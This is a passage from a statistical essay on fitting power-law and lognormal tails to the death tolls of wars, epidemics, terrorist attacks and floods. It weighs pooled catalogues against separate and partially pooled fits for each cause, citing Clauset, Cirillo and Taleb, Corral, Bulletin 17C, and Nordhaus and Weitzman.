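González-Val found no significant difference between how well a power law and a lognormal fit the pooled wars, and the power law passed the usual simulation test with a p-value of 0.18. González-Val also fitted the battle deaths of each year from 1989 to 2010 separately, using a database of conflicts that killed at least 25 people in a year. In seven of the 22 years, the fitted threshold was the lowest possible, 25 deaths, and alpha was between 0.42 and 0.52. In six other years, the threshold was above 900 deaths and alpha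 was between 1.1 and 3.7. Alpha's rise with the threshold suggests that the tail bends downwards, as a lognormal's does, although each year has only 30 to 53 conflicts.

The death tolls in a longer catalogue show the same bend. Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018), in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years*, analysed about 1,200 conflicts from 1400 to 2000, compiled by the political scientist Peter Brecke. A lognormal distribution fitted the death tolls best. A power law fitted to the middle of the distribution had an alpha of 0.60, and one fitted to the largest conflicts had an alpha of 1.12. Martelloni and colleagues fitted curves to the plotted probabilities of exceeding each death toll, which gives unreliable exponents and error estimates, but the gap between 0.60 and 1.12 is large.

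After each toll was divided by the world population at the time, a power law with an alpha of 0.89 fitted better than a lognormal. This power law calls for caution because multiplying the sizes by different factors for different periods is itself a kind of mixing, and it can stretch a tail. The world had about 400 million people in the Middle Ages and 7.2 billion in 2015, so the adjustment makes a medieval war look 18 times as large as a modern war with the same toll. Clauset's separate objection is that the adjustment assumes a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population grew. Dividing by population makes sense for measuring how much of humanity a war killed, but the resulting exponent doesn't show how wars grow.

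Cirillo and Taleb's catalogue includes civil wars, wars between states, and the violence of Stalin's and Mao's regimes against their own citizens. Alpha is 0.67 for the unscaled tolls, 0.63 after scaling them to today's population, and 0.71 for the unscaled tolls of conflicts since 1500.

Their waiting times provide a simple check on whether the tail is straight. Conflicts that killed at least half a million people came once every 24 years on average, those that killed at least 5 million every 93 years, and those that killed at least 50 million every 346 years. The first tenfold increase in size made the wait 3.9 times as long and the second made it 3.7 times as long, which correspond to alphas of 0.59 and 0.57. The tail shows no sign of a bend up to 50 million deaths, though very few conflicts are that large and several of those are old ones with doubtful tolls.

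Cirillo and Taleb don't take this straight line as evidence of a common cause. "We are not assuming the existence of a unique conflict generator process," they write, since conflicts in different centuries and continents are likely to have different origins. On this reading, the power law summarizes a record of conflicts with different causes.

The table puts the five estimates for whole wars into one convention.

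| Study | Conflicts | Fitted above | Events above | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 between states, 1823–2003 | 7,061 battle deaths | 51 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| González-Val | 447 between states, civil and colonial, 1816–2007 | 9,540 battle deaths | not reported | 0.74 ± 0.11 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 662 of all kinds, 1816–2007 | 3,000 deaths | not reported | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 of all kinds, 1–2015 | 25,000 deaths | 331 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
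| Martelloni and colleagues | about 1,200 of all kinds, 1400–2000 | largest conflicts only | not reported | 1.12 |

The strongest reason to think that the heavy tail of wars is real is that escalation could plausibly produce it. Clauset and colleagues estimate that each further year of fighting brings a 10% chance that annual deaths will at least roughly double and a 1% chance that they will grow tenfold or more. They simulated civil wars by drawing durations, first-year deaths and yearly growth factors from the historical record. The simulated wars closely matched the real distribution of sizes, although the model had no fitted parameters. A version without escalation produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

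For wars between states they had detailed data on only 22 conflicts, so they adapted the civil-war model. They multiplied first-year deaths by 20, doubled the rate of escalation, and removed the tendency of large wars to de-escalate. The result closely matched the tolls of the 95 wars since 1823, which shows that escalation can produce the heavy tail without a mixture of different kinds of war. This match is weaker evidence than the civil-war result because they chose the adjustments to suit the data, and other variants of the model also worked. The model takes first-year deaths from the historical record and doesn't explain why some wars start so much larger than others, so part of the spread in final sizes could still come from pooling.

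### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb followed their work on wars with *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020). They collected 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and estimated an alpha of 0.62 for those with more than 200,000 deaths. The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same list in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He accepts that a power law is compatible with the largest events but argues that a lognormal explains the data at least as well.

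| Analysis | Epidemics | Fitted above | Events above | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 72, 429 BC–2020 | 200,000 deaths | between 21 and 43 | 0.62 |
| Corral | the same 72 | 33,000 deaths | 43 | 0.34 |
| Corral | the same 72 | 364,000 deaths | 21 | 0.45 |
| Corral | 50 of them, 1485–2000 | 14,000 deaths | 38 | 0.33 |

The threshold alone doesn't explain why the two analyses disagree. Cirillo and Taleb's threshold of 200,000 deaths lies between two of Corral's, but their exponent of 0.62 is higher than both of the corresponding alphas. Much of the difference probably comes from the models. Cirillo and Taleb used a generalized Pareto distribution, which on a log-log plot can curve just above the threshold and straightens out further up, so its exponent describes the far tail. Corral fitted a power law, which has to be straight from the threshold onwards.

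A lognormal fits all 72 epidemics, with a p-value of 0.94. The power law fitted above 33,000 deaths has a p-value of only 0.20, but Corral's method picks the lowest threshold at which the p-value passes 0.20, so comparing the two p-values is biased against the power law. The better evidence for the lognormal is that the power law's exponent, alpha, keeps rising with the threshold, from 0.34 to 0.45 and eventually above 1. Corral found the same rise in simulated lognormal data.

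For the 21 largest epidemics, the lognormal doesn't fit significantly better than the power law. These epidemics are too few to show which distribution the far tail follows, because the largest values from a lognormal can look like a power law too. In Corral's simulations of 72 lognormal values, the largest 23 did so on average.

The two curves diverge only among the very largest epidemics. Of epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people, 31% kill more than a million according to Corral's power law and 35% according to the lognormal. The shares that kill more than 100 million are 6.3% and 2.6%, and the shares that kill more than a billion are 2.9% and 0.4%. The power law therefore implies that one or two of the 43 epidemics in the sample should have killed more than a billion people. That is far more than were alive at the time of the Black Death, so the power law must bend somewhere. The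 lognormal bends gradually and implies 0.2 epidemics of that size.

A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, but it can still imply an enormous risk. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the fitted lognormal gives an expected final toll of 109 million. The 18 recorded epidemics that killed at least a million people averaged 21 million deaths, and Corral thinks the 109 million figure is exaggerated.

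The list has large gaps. It includes only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Corral names ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Restricting the list to the better-documented period from 1485 to 2000 removes the Black Death but hardly changes alpha, so the estimate doesn't seem to depend much on the largest event. However, epidemics may be missing from every period in a similar way.

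Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, built a separate dataset that starts in 1600. They measured intensity, meaning deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration, and found that one generalized Pareto distribution describes it over four orders of magnitude. They report an exponent of −0.71 for the far tail. This must be the exponent of the probability of exceeding a given intensity, because a density that fell so slowly could not integrate to one. Alpha is therefore 0.71. The figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a slow epidemic has a lower intensity than a fast one with the same death toll.

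Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year varied widely, while the distribution of intensity stayed the same. As a result, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% between 1600 and the present. A forecaster who gets the exponent right but uses the rate from the wrong century could misestimate that chance by a factor of six.

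### A ceiling on the death toll

Because no death toll can exceed the world population, Cirillo and Taleb transform each toll Y into

Z = L − H ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world population. Z is almost the same as Y for any conflict in the record. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War increase by only half a percent. But as Y approaches the whole population, Z goes to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy tail to Z, where no limit gets in the way, and then convert the result back to deaths to get a finite average.

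They call this average the shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, it is 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. They argue that the historical average is misleadingly low because a sample from a heavy tail will usually miss the rare events that contribute most to the average.

That argument holds if the tail continues to the limit, but the size of the correction depends on events that nobody has seen. The fitted parameters imply that about one conflict in 550 above the threshold would kill more than 63% of humanity. Such conflicts account for at least a fifth of the shadow mean, although no conflict on record has killed more than 19% of humanity.

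*Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) criticises the transformation itself, which Cirillo and Taleb also used for epidemics. The transformation takes the probability that an unlimited power law would assign to tolls larger than the total population and moves most of it to just below that limit. The model therefore makes the death of nearly everyone more likely than the death of, say, half of humanity, and Corral sees no physical reason for that.

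To show how much depends on this choice, Corral kept alpha at 0.62 and tried other ways of limiting the tail. The average toll of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths was 26.5 million with Cirillo and Taleb's transformation and 18.3 million with a power law that simply stops at the world population. With tails that start to fall off earlier, it could be as low as 2.7 million. The recorded average is 14 million. All these models have almost the same shape over most of the observed range, so we can't use the data to choose between them, and even an exact value of alpha would not be enough to calculate the expected number of deaths.

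### Pools within each label

Fitting wars and epidemics separately can still pool different kinds of event within each category, such as plague with influenza or local rebellions with world wars.

Corral describes how this could work for epidemics, using a simple model in which each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out and the sizes have an exponential tail. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by chance or spreads without limit. The sizes follow a power law, with an alpha of 0.5, only if R is exactly 1. The historical record mixes diseases with different values of R, so the pooled distribution depends on how common each value is.

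Suppose the values of R are spread evenly just below 1. An outbreak follows the power law only up to a size of roughly 1/(1 − R)², so it can reach a size x only if R is within about 1/√x of 1. The share of diseases with R that close to 1 falls as x to the power −0.5. Among these diseases, the chance that an outbreak reaches x also falls as x to the power −0.5. Multiplying the two gives an alpha of 1, although every disease in the pool has a thin tail. This mixture can't explain the record by itself, because an alpha of 1 means a lighter tail than the estimates of 0.34 to 0.62.

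Corral also suggests how epidemics could produce a real power law. When an epidemic becomes large, people change their behaviour and governments intervene, which pushes R down towards 1. If the response holds R there, the final sizes would have an alpha close to 0.5, within the range of the historical estimates. The idea is plausible but highly simplified. Responses differ between diseases and centuries, and Corral notes that a few people who infect very many others would raise alpha above 0.5.

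Data from a single war can also pool different kinds of violence. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* divides the armed conflict in Colombia into segments and fits a power law to the deaths per event in each. Alpha varies broadly around 1.5, and a resampling analysis suggests that part of this variation reflects which armed groups were fighting. Different combinations of groups seem to produce different tails, which counts against the study's conclusion that the power law is a sign of the same generative process behind all the events.

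Alpha can also change over time. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports that most values for the two wars lie between 1.5 and 2.5, with temporary falls during periods with deadlier events. The statistical support is weak because there are relatively few events. If the falls are real, a single exponent for either war would average over calmer and more violent phases.

Clauset raises a similar possibility for wars between states. Their sizes and timing since 1823 are consistent with an unchanging process, which Clauset calls a mystery given the huge changes in population, technology and the number of states. One explanation is that after 1945 war became rarer among European powers and more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so the global pattern appeared unchanged. If so, the power law has stayed stable partly by coincidence, and it could shift if one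 region changed without the others.

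## Fitting each cause separately and adding the results

A forecaster can fit a separate curve to each cause of catastrophe and add up the rates that the curves imply. This avoids the errors that come from pooling causes, but each curve is then fitted to fewer events.

### Adding exceedance rates

For each cause, the analyst estimates the yearly number of events above a threshold and fits a distribution to their sizes. Together these give the cause's exceedance rate, and adding the rates for all causes gives

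R(x) = ν₁S₁(x) + ν₂S₂(x) + …

where ν is a cause's yearly number of events above its threshold and S(x) is the chance that such an event exceeds x. The causes can have different thresholds, as long as x lies above all of them, and different kinds of tail. They can also have records of different lengths, so an analyst can use 200 years of wars and 500 years of epidemics without discarding anything.

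If events happen independently and at constant rates, the chance of at least one event above x in T years is 1 − e^(−R(x)T). The expected numbers of events from each cause can be added even when the causes are linked, provided that each event appears on only one list. But if wars set off epidemics, catastrophes arrive in clusters, and the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. Linked disasters also need a separate term for their combined toll.

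In the earlier catalogue, 90% of events above 10,000 deaths come from a cause with an alpha of 1.5 and the other 10% from a cause with an alpha of 0.5. If the catalogue gains one such event every ten years on average, the lighter-tailed cause produces 0.09 events a year and the heavier-tailed one 0.01.

| Deaths exceeded | Lighter cause, events per year | Heavier cause, events per year | Separate fits, added | Single pooled fit |
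|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 | once in 170 years | once in 180 years |
| 1 million | 0.00009 | 0.001 | once in 920 years | once in 3,200 years |
| 10 million | 0.000003 | 0.00032 | once in 3,100 years | once in 56,000 years |
| 100 million | 0.00000009 | 0.0001 | once in 10,000 years | once in a million years |

The separate fits in the table use the true exponents, which a real analyst has to estimate. A record of 1,000 years would contain about ten events from the heavier cause, so the standard error of its alpha would be 0.16. An event above 100 million deaths comes once in 2,300 years if alpha is one standard error lower, and once in 43,000 years if it is one standard error higher. These return times differ about twentyfold, and the range between them has only a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. Narrowing the gap to a factor of two would take roughly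 180 events from the heavier cause, or 18,000 years of records.

The pooled fit looks more precise because it uses all 100 events. The usual formula gives its alpha a standard error of 0.125, and moving alpha one standard error either way changes the estimated frequency only tenfold. But even an alpha two standard errors below the pooled estimate puts an event above 100 million deaths at once in 100,000 years, which is ten times too rare.

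To account for uncertainty in the rates and alphas, the analyst can draw each cause's values at random from distributions that reflect how well the data determine them, calculate R(x), and repeat this thousands of times. The average R(x) can differ a lot from the one calculated from the best estimates, because an alpha below the best estimate raises the rate of huge events by more than an alpha equally far above it reduces the rate. If the uncertainty about the heavier cause's alpha follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.16, the average rate of events above 100 million deaths is once in 4,400 years, compared with once in 10,000 years using the best estimates. The average is the right figure for calculating expected losses, though much of it comes from low values of alpha that ten events are too few to rule out.

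### Terrorist attacks, pooled and split by weapon

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied both approaches to the same data. They asked how likely it was that, between 1968 and 2007, terrorists somewhere in the world would carry out an attack as large as that of 11 September 2001. Their database, RAND-MIPT, lists 13,274 deadly attacks in those years. They took the size of the 2001 attack to be the 2,749 deaths in New York, and removed that attack from the data before fitting. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

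For attacks that killed at least ten people, the pooled power law has an alpha of 1.4 ± 0.1 and passes the simulation test with a p-value of 0.40. In a simplified version of the calculation, each of the 994 such attacks has a (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 0.00038, chance of reaching 2,749 deaths. The expected number of attacks that large over the 40 years is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 32%.

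Clauset and Woodard used the bootstrap for their main estimates. They drew thousands of new datasets at random from the recorded attacks, so that some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They then fitted the tail to each dataset and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried two alternatives to the power law.

| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
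|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

They concluded that the chance was 11% to 35%. They would have called the attack statistically unlikely if the chance had been below 1%. When they re-estimated the threshold for each resampled dataset, 15% of the datasets gave a threshold of four or five deaths and a heavier tail, with an alpha of about 1.2. They attribute this to a slight bend in the data, which they think may come from combining several types of local event.

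In an appendix, they fitted a separate threshold and alpha to each of six categories of weapon. They then simulated attacks of each kind and counted how often at least one attack killed 2,749 or more people.

| Weapon | Chance of at least one such attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37.4% | 16.7–76.6% |
| Fire | 13.7% | 1.2–33.9% |
| Firearms | 11.8% | 1.5–32.0% |
| Other or unknown | 5.5% | 0–23.6% |
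| Chemical or biological | 2.3% | 0–8.5% |
| Knives | 0.9% | 0.1–2.1% |
| Any weapon | 56.4% | 33.8–83.9% |

The six separate chances add up to 72%, which overstates the chance of at least one huge attack because simulated histories with huge attacks of more than one kind are counted more than once. If the categories are independent, multiplying the six chances of no such attack gives a 43.6% chance of none at all, so the chance of at least one is 56.4%, as shown in the last row. That corresponds to 0.83 expected huge attacks in 40 years, about twice the 0.43 expected under the pooled power law with an estimated threshold.

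Clauset and Woodard describe their result as robust to the type of weapon. That is fair for the 1% cut-off, and the intervals overlap, but 56% is well outside the range of 11% to 35%. Two effects probably contribute to the increase. A single line fitted to power laws with different exponents tends to run too low for the largest events, and smaller groups have less certain exponents, which raises the average chance.

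Their figures for international attacks suggest the same thing. These attacks make up 12% of the database and have a much heavier tail, with an alpha of about 0.9. The estimated chance that at least one of them would match the 2001 attack is 47.5%, compared with 35% for attacks of all kinds. Both figures can't be right, because a subset can't be more likely than the full dataset to contain such an attack. The intervals overlap here too, so the discrepancy could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if numerous domestic attacks with a lighter tail had steepened the pooled line. Clauset and Woodard nevertheless advise caution with subsets and consider the full dataset the best guide to large attacks of all types.

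Estimates for small groups can also be very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Attacks in economically developed countries make up about 5% of the database. The estimated chance that one of them would be as large as the 2001 attack is 3% when the threshold is set by the fitting method and 23% when it is fixed at ten deaths.

### The attack in the category "other"

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, an earlier paper that Clauset co-wrote, classes the 2001 attack as unconventional. Unconventional weapons fall under "other", which is not one of the categories that dominate the estimate. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, points out that such a carefully planned attack may not come from the same distribution as shootings and bombings. If so, the figure for "other" is the relevant one, about 6% with an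 interval that reaches zero, and the attack looks more like an outlier.

The objection is good, though 6% is still above the 1% cut-off. The category is also a poor reference class for hijacked airliners, because it includes every weapon that did not fit elsewhere, as well as unknown ones. Splitting the data by weapon removed some of the mixing, but the rest remains in the category that contains the attack in question.

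Mohler also doubts the estimate for explosives, which contributes most to the total. The power law fits medium-sized bombings well but not the 40 to 50 deadliest, and the method for choosing the threshold tends to miss poor fits that far out. Fitting a line that bends at 80 deaths, with 43 bombings above the bend, cuts the chance for explosives from 37% to about 4%. Using that 4% for explosives lowers the total for all six weapons from 56% to 33%. The evidence for the bend is modest, since Mohler chose its position by eye and the test in its favour has a p-value of 0.07. But even when each weapon is fitted separately, a bad fit to the category that contributes most can distort the forecast.

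Clauset and Woodard's reply, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, does not directly address the point about "other". They defend the power law as the only tail model with published mechanisms that could explain the sizes of terrorist attacks. They also argue that simple models give some protection against overfitting, a risk that grows as the threshold rises and fewer events remain. They say their method does not require every attack to be an independent draw from one distribution, because a more detailed model could include correlations between attacks.

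The first two arguments are reasons to prefer a power law to a line with a bend in it, but not to think that all weapons share the same power law. Clauset and Woodard themselves call it a puzzle that the worldwide distribution is so smooth when individual attacks depend so much on circumstance. Schoenberg (2013), in another discussion under the same title, observes that the sizes could nearly follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent draws from one distribution.

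The intervals may be too narrow as well. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), also writing in the discussion, tested the bootstrap on simulated data, for which they knew the true chance of a catastrophic event. They used three distributions, each with the threshold either given or estimated, and generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 values for each of the six combinations. The method worked about as well as it should in four of them. In the other two, the 90% intervals contained the true chance only 64% and 71% of the time.

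In Clauset and Woodard's forecast, the future number of attacks mattered more than the exponent. They estimated the chance of an attack on the scale of 2001 occurring from 2012 to 2021. Under the power law, it was 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% with 2,000, and 94% with 10,000. The exponent mattered less because 994 attacks above the threshold determined it fairly well, and the forecast reached only 275 times the threshold. By contrast, in the example with ten events and a target 10,000 times the threshold, almost all the uncertainty comes from the exponent.

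### Floods with several causes

Hydrologists have faced the same choice for decades. Engineers design dams and levees for floods of a given rarity, such as one exceeded once a century on average, and they usually estimate the size of such floods by fitting one distribution to the largest flood of each year. But on many rivers, some of those floods come from melting snow and others from rain or hurricanes. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Mixed-Population Frequency Analysis* (1982) gives guidance on separating hurricane floods from a river's other annual peaks, and notes that the same procedure works for rainfall and snowmelt. *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis* (2001) reports that a single distribution fitted poorly when a record mixed ordinary floods with floods from tropical cyclones and ice-jam releases.

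*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the current US federal guideline, known as Bulletin 17C, says that when floods have distinct and largely independent causes, fitting a curve to each cause and then combining the curves may be more reliable. In California's Sierra Nevada, for example, analysts have studied the rain floods of November to March separately from the snowmelt floods of April to July. The guideline rejects splitting a record by calendar date alone, unless the weather behind the floods clearly differs between the periods. If analysts have no objective and physically meaningful way to separate the floods, they must treat the record as a single population.

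That last rule also makes sense for catastrophes, because any catalogue looks like a mixture if the analyst can draw the groups after seeing the sizes. However, England and colleagues warn that a river may have too few floods of each kind for a reliable split, and their working group did not evaluate the methods for combining curves.

Hydrologists usually combine the curves by multiplying the probabilities that each cause does not push the river above a given level. If snowmelt has a 1% chance of doing so in any year and hurricanes have an independent 2% chance, the chance that the river stays below that level is 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.0%. This is equivalent to adding the exceedance rates, because each chance of no event has the form e^(−R(x)T), and multiplying these terms adds their exponents.

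Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, tested whether splitting floods by type is worth the extra uncertainty. The simulations had five types of flood, each with its own generalized Pareto distribution. All five started with the same fairly light tail (an alpha of 5), and Fischer then gave one type after another a much heavier tail (an alpha of about 1.7). Other simulations varied the floods' scale or threshold. For each setting, Fischer simulated 1,000 records and measured how closely each method recovered the true size of floods as rare as once in 500 years.

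Although it has more parameters, the split model did better when the flood types differed strongly or when there were many floods a year. A catalogue of catastrophes may well meet the first condition but not the second. Even the shortest simulated records, at 30 years, contained at least 30 floods of each type, whereas the heavier cause in the worked example produces only about 10 events in 1,000 years.

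Mixing is one of several possible reasons for heavy tails in flood records. Eos' *Nine reasons why extreme floods may be worse than expected* describes hypotheses involving rainfall, how a catchment turns rain into runoff, and how reservoirs are operated. Macdonald, Merz and colleagues (2022), in *Event and catchment controls of heavy tail behavior of floods*, found that the catchment's response and the rainfall during the event mainly control how heavy the tail is, along with the season of the floods and the size of the catchment. How wet the ground was beforehand had no noticeable effect. The influence of season could reflect mixing, because snowmelt and rain floods tend to come at different times of year. But a catchment that responds more strongly to larger storms could produce a heavy tail from rain alone, and splitting the record by cause would not remove it.

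Fitting each cause separately is still not routine. The US Geological Survey's *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies* describes how the agency and the Army Corps are classifying past floods by cause in six pilot river basins. Experts assign the causes by hand from weather maps, river data and old reports, and the agencies are still comparing statistical methods to inform national guidance. People who compile data on historical catastrophes have to make similar judgements from much poorer records.

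### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between fitting one curve to everything and fitting a separate curve to each cause. The analyst estimates an exponent for each cause but assumes that the exponents are related, which moves each estimate towards the average. The less data a cause has, the further its estimate moves, and with plenty of data it hardly moves at all.

In a simple version, the logarithms of the true alphas follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of τ. The logarithm of an alpha estimated from n events has a standard error of about 1/√n, so the best compromise gives the cause's own estimate a weight of

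w = n / (n + 1/τ²)

and the average of the group a weight of 1 − w, with both on the logarithmic scale. The quantity 1/τ² works like a number of events borrowed from the other causes. If τ is zero, all causes share one alpha and the data are fully pooled. If τ is very large, nothing is borrowed and the fits are separate.

Suppose the group has a central alpha of 0.5 and a τ of 0.25. About 95% of causes then have an alpha between 0.30 and 0.82, close to the range of most published estimates for wars, epidemics and natural disasters, and the group adds information worth 16 events to each cause's estimate. For the ten-event cause in the worked example, the estimate stays at 0.5, but its standard error falls from 0.16 to 0.10. Moving alpha from one standard error below the estimate to one above now changes the rate of events with more than 100 million deaths about sixfold, compared with almost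 twentyfold before.

The next table shows what happens to a cause whose own events suggest a lighter tail, with an alpha of 1.5. If that estimate is taken at face value, one event in 32,000 exceeds a thousand times the threshold.

| Events | Weight on the cause's own data | Partially pooled alpha | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.59 | 1 in 61 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.76 | 1 in 190 |
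| 90 | 85% | 1.27 | 1 in 6,500 |

With three events, the number of natural disasters on Steinhardt's longer list, the estimate comes almost entirely from the other causes. That is reasonable, because three events say very little about a tail, but the result then depends on τ. If τ is 0.5, the cause borrows only four events and the chance in the first row falls to 1 in 250. An analyst with only four or five causes can't estimate τ well from the data, so it is best to report the answer for several values. (For a cause with no events at all, everything is borrowed.)

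Flood engineers already use a form of partial pooling. A single extreme flood can greatly change the shape of the curve fitted to one river gauge's record, so England and colleagues recommend averaging that shape with an estimate for the surrounding region. But when an analyst has separated the floods by cause, they allow only a regional estimate developed for that type of flood. Splitting the record therefore removes some of the information that would have made each fit more stable.

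Gill (2013) makes a similar suggestion about terrorism. He suspects that the data contain two or more eras, and would prefer one model that includes the characteristics of each attack to a series of separate fits. He also proposes Bayesian updating of the estimates from one period with data from the next. Both approaches use data from some groups of attacks to inform estimates for others, without treating the groups as identical.

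Chemical and biological attacks show how much judgement this takes. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* lists only 19 of them, and one accounts for 96% of the casualties. The paper gives an alpha of 0.5 ± 0.2 for the number of people killed or injured, compared with 1.17 ± 0.09 for the category "other". If the exponents for different weapons clustered around 1.2 with a τ of 0.25, partial pooling would raise the alpha for chemical and biological attacks to about 0.9 and make the estimated probability of enormous attacks much lower. This would improve the estimate if one unusual attack had exaggerated the tail, but it would be a serious mistake if these weapons can harm far more people than guns or bombs.

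The method assumes that, before looking at the sizes, the analyst has no reason to expect one cause to have a heavier tail than another. If there is such a reason, the cause belongs in a different group, or the model should include whatever makes it different. The data can sometimes show that this assumption is wrong. The eight famines on Steinhardt's strict list have an alpha of around 3. Partial pooling with a central alpha of 0.5 and 16 borrowed events reduces it to about 0.9, which implies that one in eight famines above the 1% threshold would kill more than 10% of humanity. But if alpha were 0.9, the chance that all eight would stay below 1.7% of humanity, as they did, is only about 1 in 2,000, so famines should not be pooled with plagues and wars with these settings.

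## When a pooled distribution is the right one

Pooling is the right choice when a question covers catastrophes of any cause. Someone planning emergency food stocks, for example, may want to know how often any catastrophe above a given size happens. The mixture is then the distribution they need, and they can estimate it directly from a pooled catalogue.

Within the range of the record, pooling and splitting give the same answer. The famines, wars and epidemics on Steinhardt's strict list total 17 events whether an analyst counts them separately or together. The results differ only once an analyst replaces the counts with fitted curves. Counting also avoids most arguments about causes, since the Taiping Rebellion adds one event to the total whether the compiler calls it a war or a famine. The count is a poor guide to the future if the mix of causes changes, and it can't give a rate for events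 larger than any on record.

Pooling can also be right for a new process that has no history of its own.

### A new process as one more draw

If a forecaster knows nothing that sets a new process apart from past ones, they can reasonably treat it as one more draw from the population of past processes. This relies on the cases being exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves the forecaster's joint probability for their sizes unchanged.

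Exchangeability describes what the forecaster knows, so two processes can be exchangeable even if they work in completely different ways. A simple test is to imagine a bet, made before seeing any death tolls, on which of two processes will have the deadlier first event. A forecaster who prefers one side of the bet has information that pooling would throw away. (Partial pooling depends on the same judgement.)

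If a new process is exchangeable with past ones, the predicted chance that its first event exceeds x is the average of that chance across the past processes. This average weights the processes equally, whereas a pooled catalogue weights each process by its number of events. In the earlier example, three exponential processes that average 10,000, 100,000 and a million deaths per event produce 90%, 9% and 1% of events. If a new process is equally likely to resemble any of the three, its first event has a 12% chance of killing more than a million people. The pooled catalogue gives 0.37%, because most of its events come from the least deadly process.

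The catalogue's figure is right for the next event from the three existing processes. It also helps estimate the new process's annual rate. If the new process is equally likely to share the frequency and average toll of each of the three, its expected annual number of events with more than a million deaths is a third of the catalogue's.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a pooled history in this way to judge how badly climate change could damage the economy. He collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, whatever their cause. Falls of more than 15% had an alpha of 4.2 ± 0.16, and falls of more than 70% had an alpha of 2.4 ± 0.75. He concluded that the tail of economic disasters isn't heavy enough to make the expected loss infinite. The error of 0.16 is probably too small, because the periods overlap.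 The drop in alpha at higher thresholds is what we would expect if one cause had a heavier tail than the others.

Nordhaus accepts that climate shocks differ from wars and revolutions, but argues that they raise similar problems of adaptation, trade, aid and conflict. His data give some reason to doubt that the causes are exchangeable. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices account for many of the worst falls in output, while only one of 25 large natural disasters coincided with such a fall. That disaster was in Iran, and he thinks revolution was the more likely cause of the fall there.

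Martin Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) gives a different reason for doubt. Weitzman points out that carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years and had since reached 385. It had risen by 25 parts per million in a decade, a rise that no earlier 1,000-year period in the ice-core record exceeded. This information distinguishes climate change from the economic disasters since 1950, but it doesn't show how much worse the damage would be.

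### How an unknown scale makes the predicted tail heavier

A forecaster can predict a heavy tail for a new process without any catalogue, because the scale of the process is unknown. Weitzman (2009) gives the best-known version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. An outcome y is a known average plus a random shock, and the shock is a scale s multiplied by a variable Z. Z can be thin-tailed or even have a maximum. The forecaster doesn't know s and has to infer it from n past outcomes and a prior, meaning the probabilities given to values of s before seeing any data.

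Weitzman uses a prior density proportional to s^(−k). Each past outcome multiplies the density at large s by roughly 1/s, because a distribution ten times as wide makes any given outcome about a tenth as probable. After n outcomes, the density of s falls as s^(−(n+k)). An extreme outcome is most likely to come from a large s, so the density of the next outcome falls in the same way. The predicted tail is therefore a power law with an alpha of n + k − 1, and each further observation raises alpha by one.

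When k is 1, the prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of s, and alpha equals n. Suppose Z is normal and the forecaster has seen ten outcomes. The predicted chance that the next one lies more than five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,700. If the standard deviation were known, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. A long record of outcomes would still look normal, because the heavy tail in the forecast comes from the forecaster's ignorance of s.

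Weitzman's outcome is the logarithm of future consumption, but the same reasoning applies directly to death tolls. Suppose a process has exponential tolls with an unknown average, and the prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of that average. After n events that killed T people in total, the chance that the next event kills more than x is

(1 + x/T)^(−n)

This is the earlier formula for a pool of exponential processes, except that the gamma distribution now describes uncertainty about a single process.

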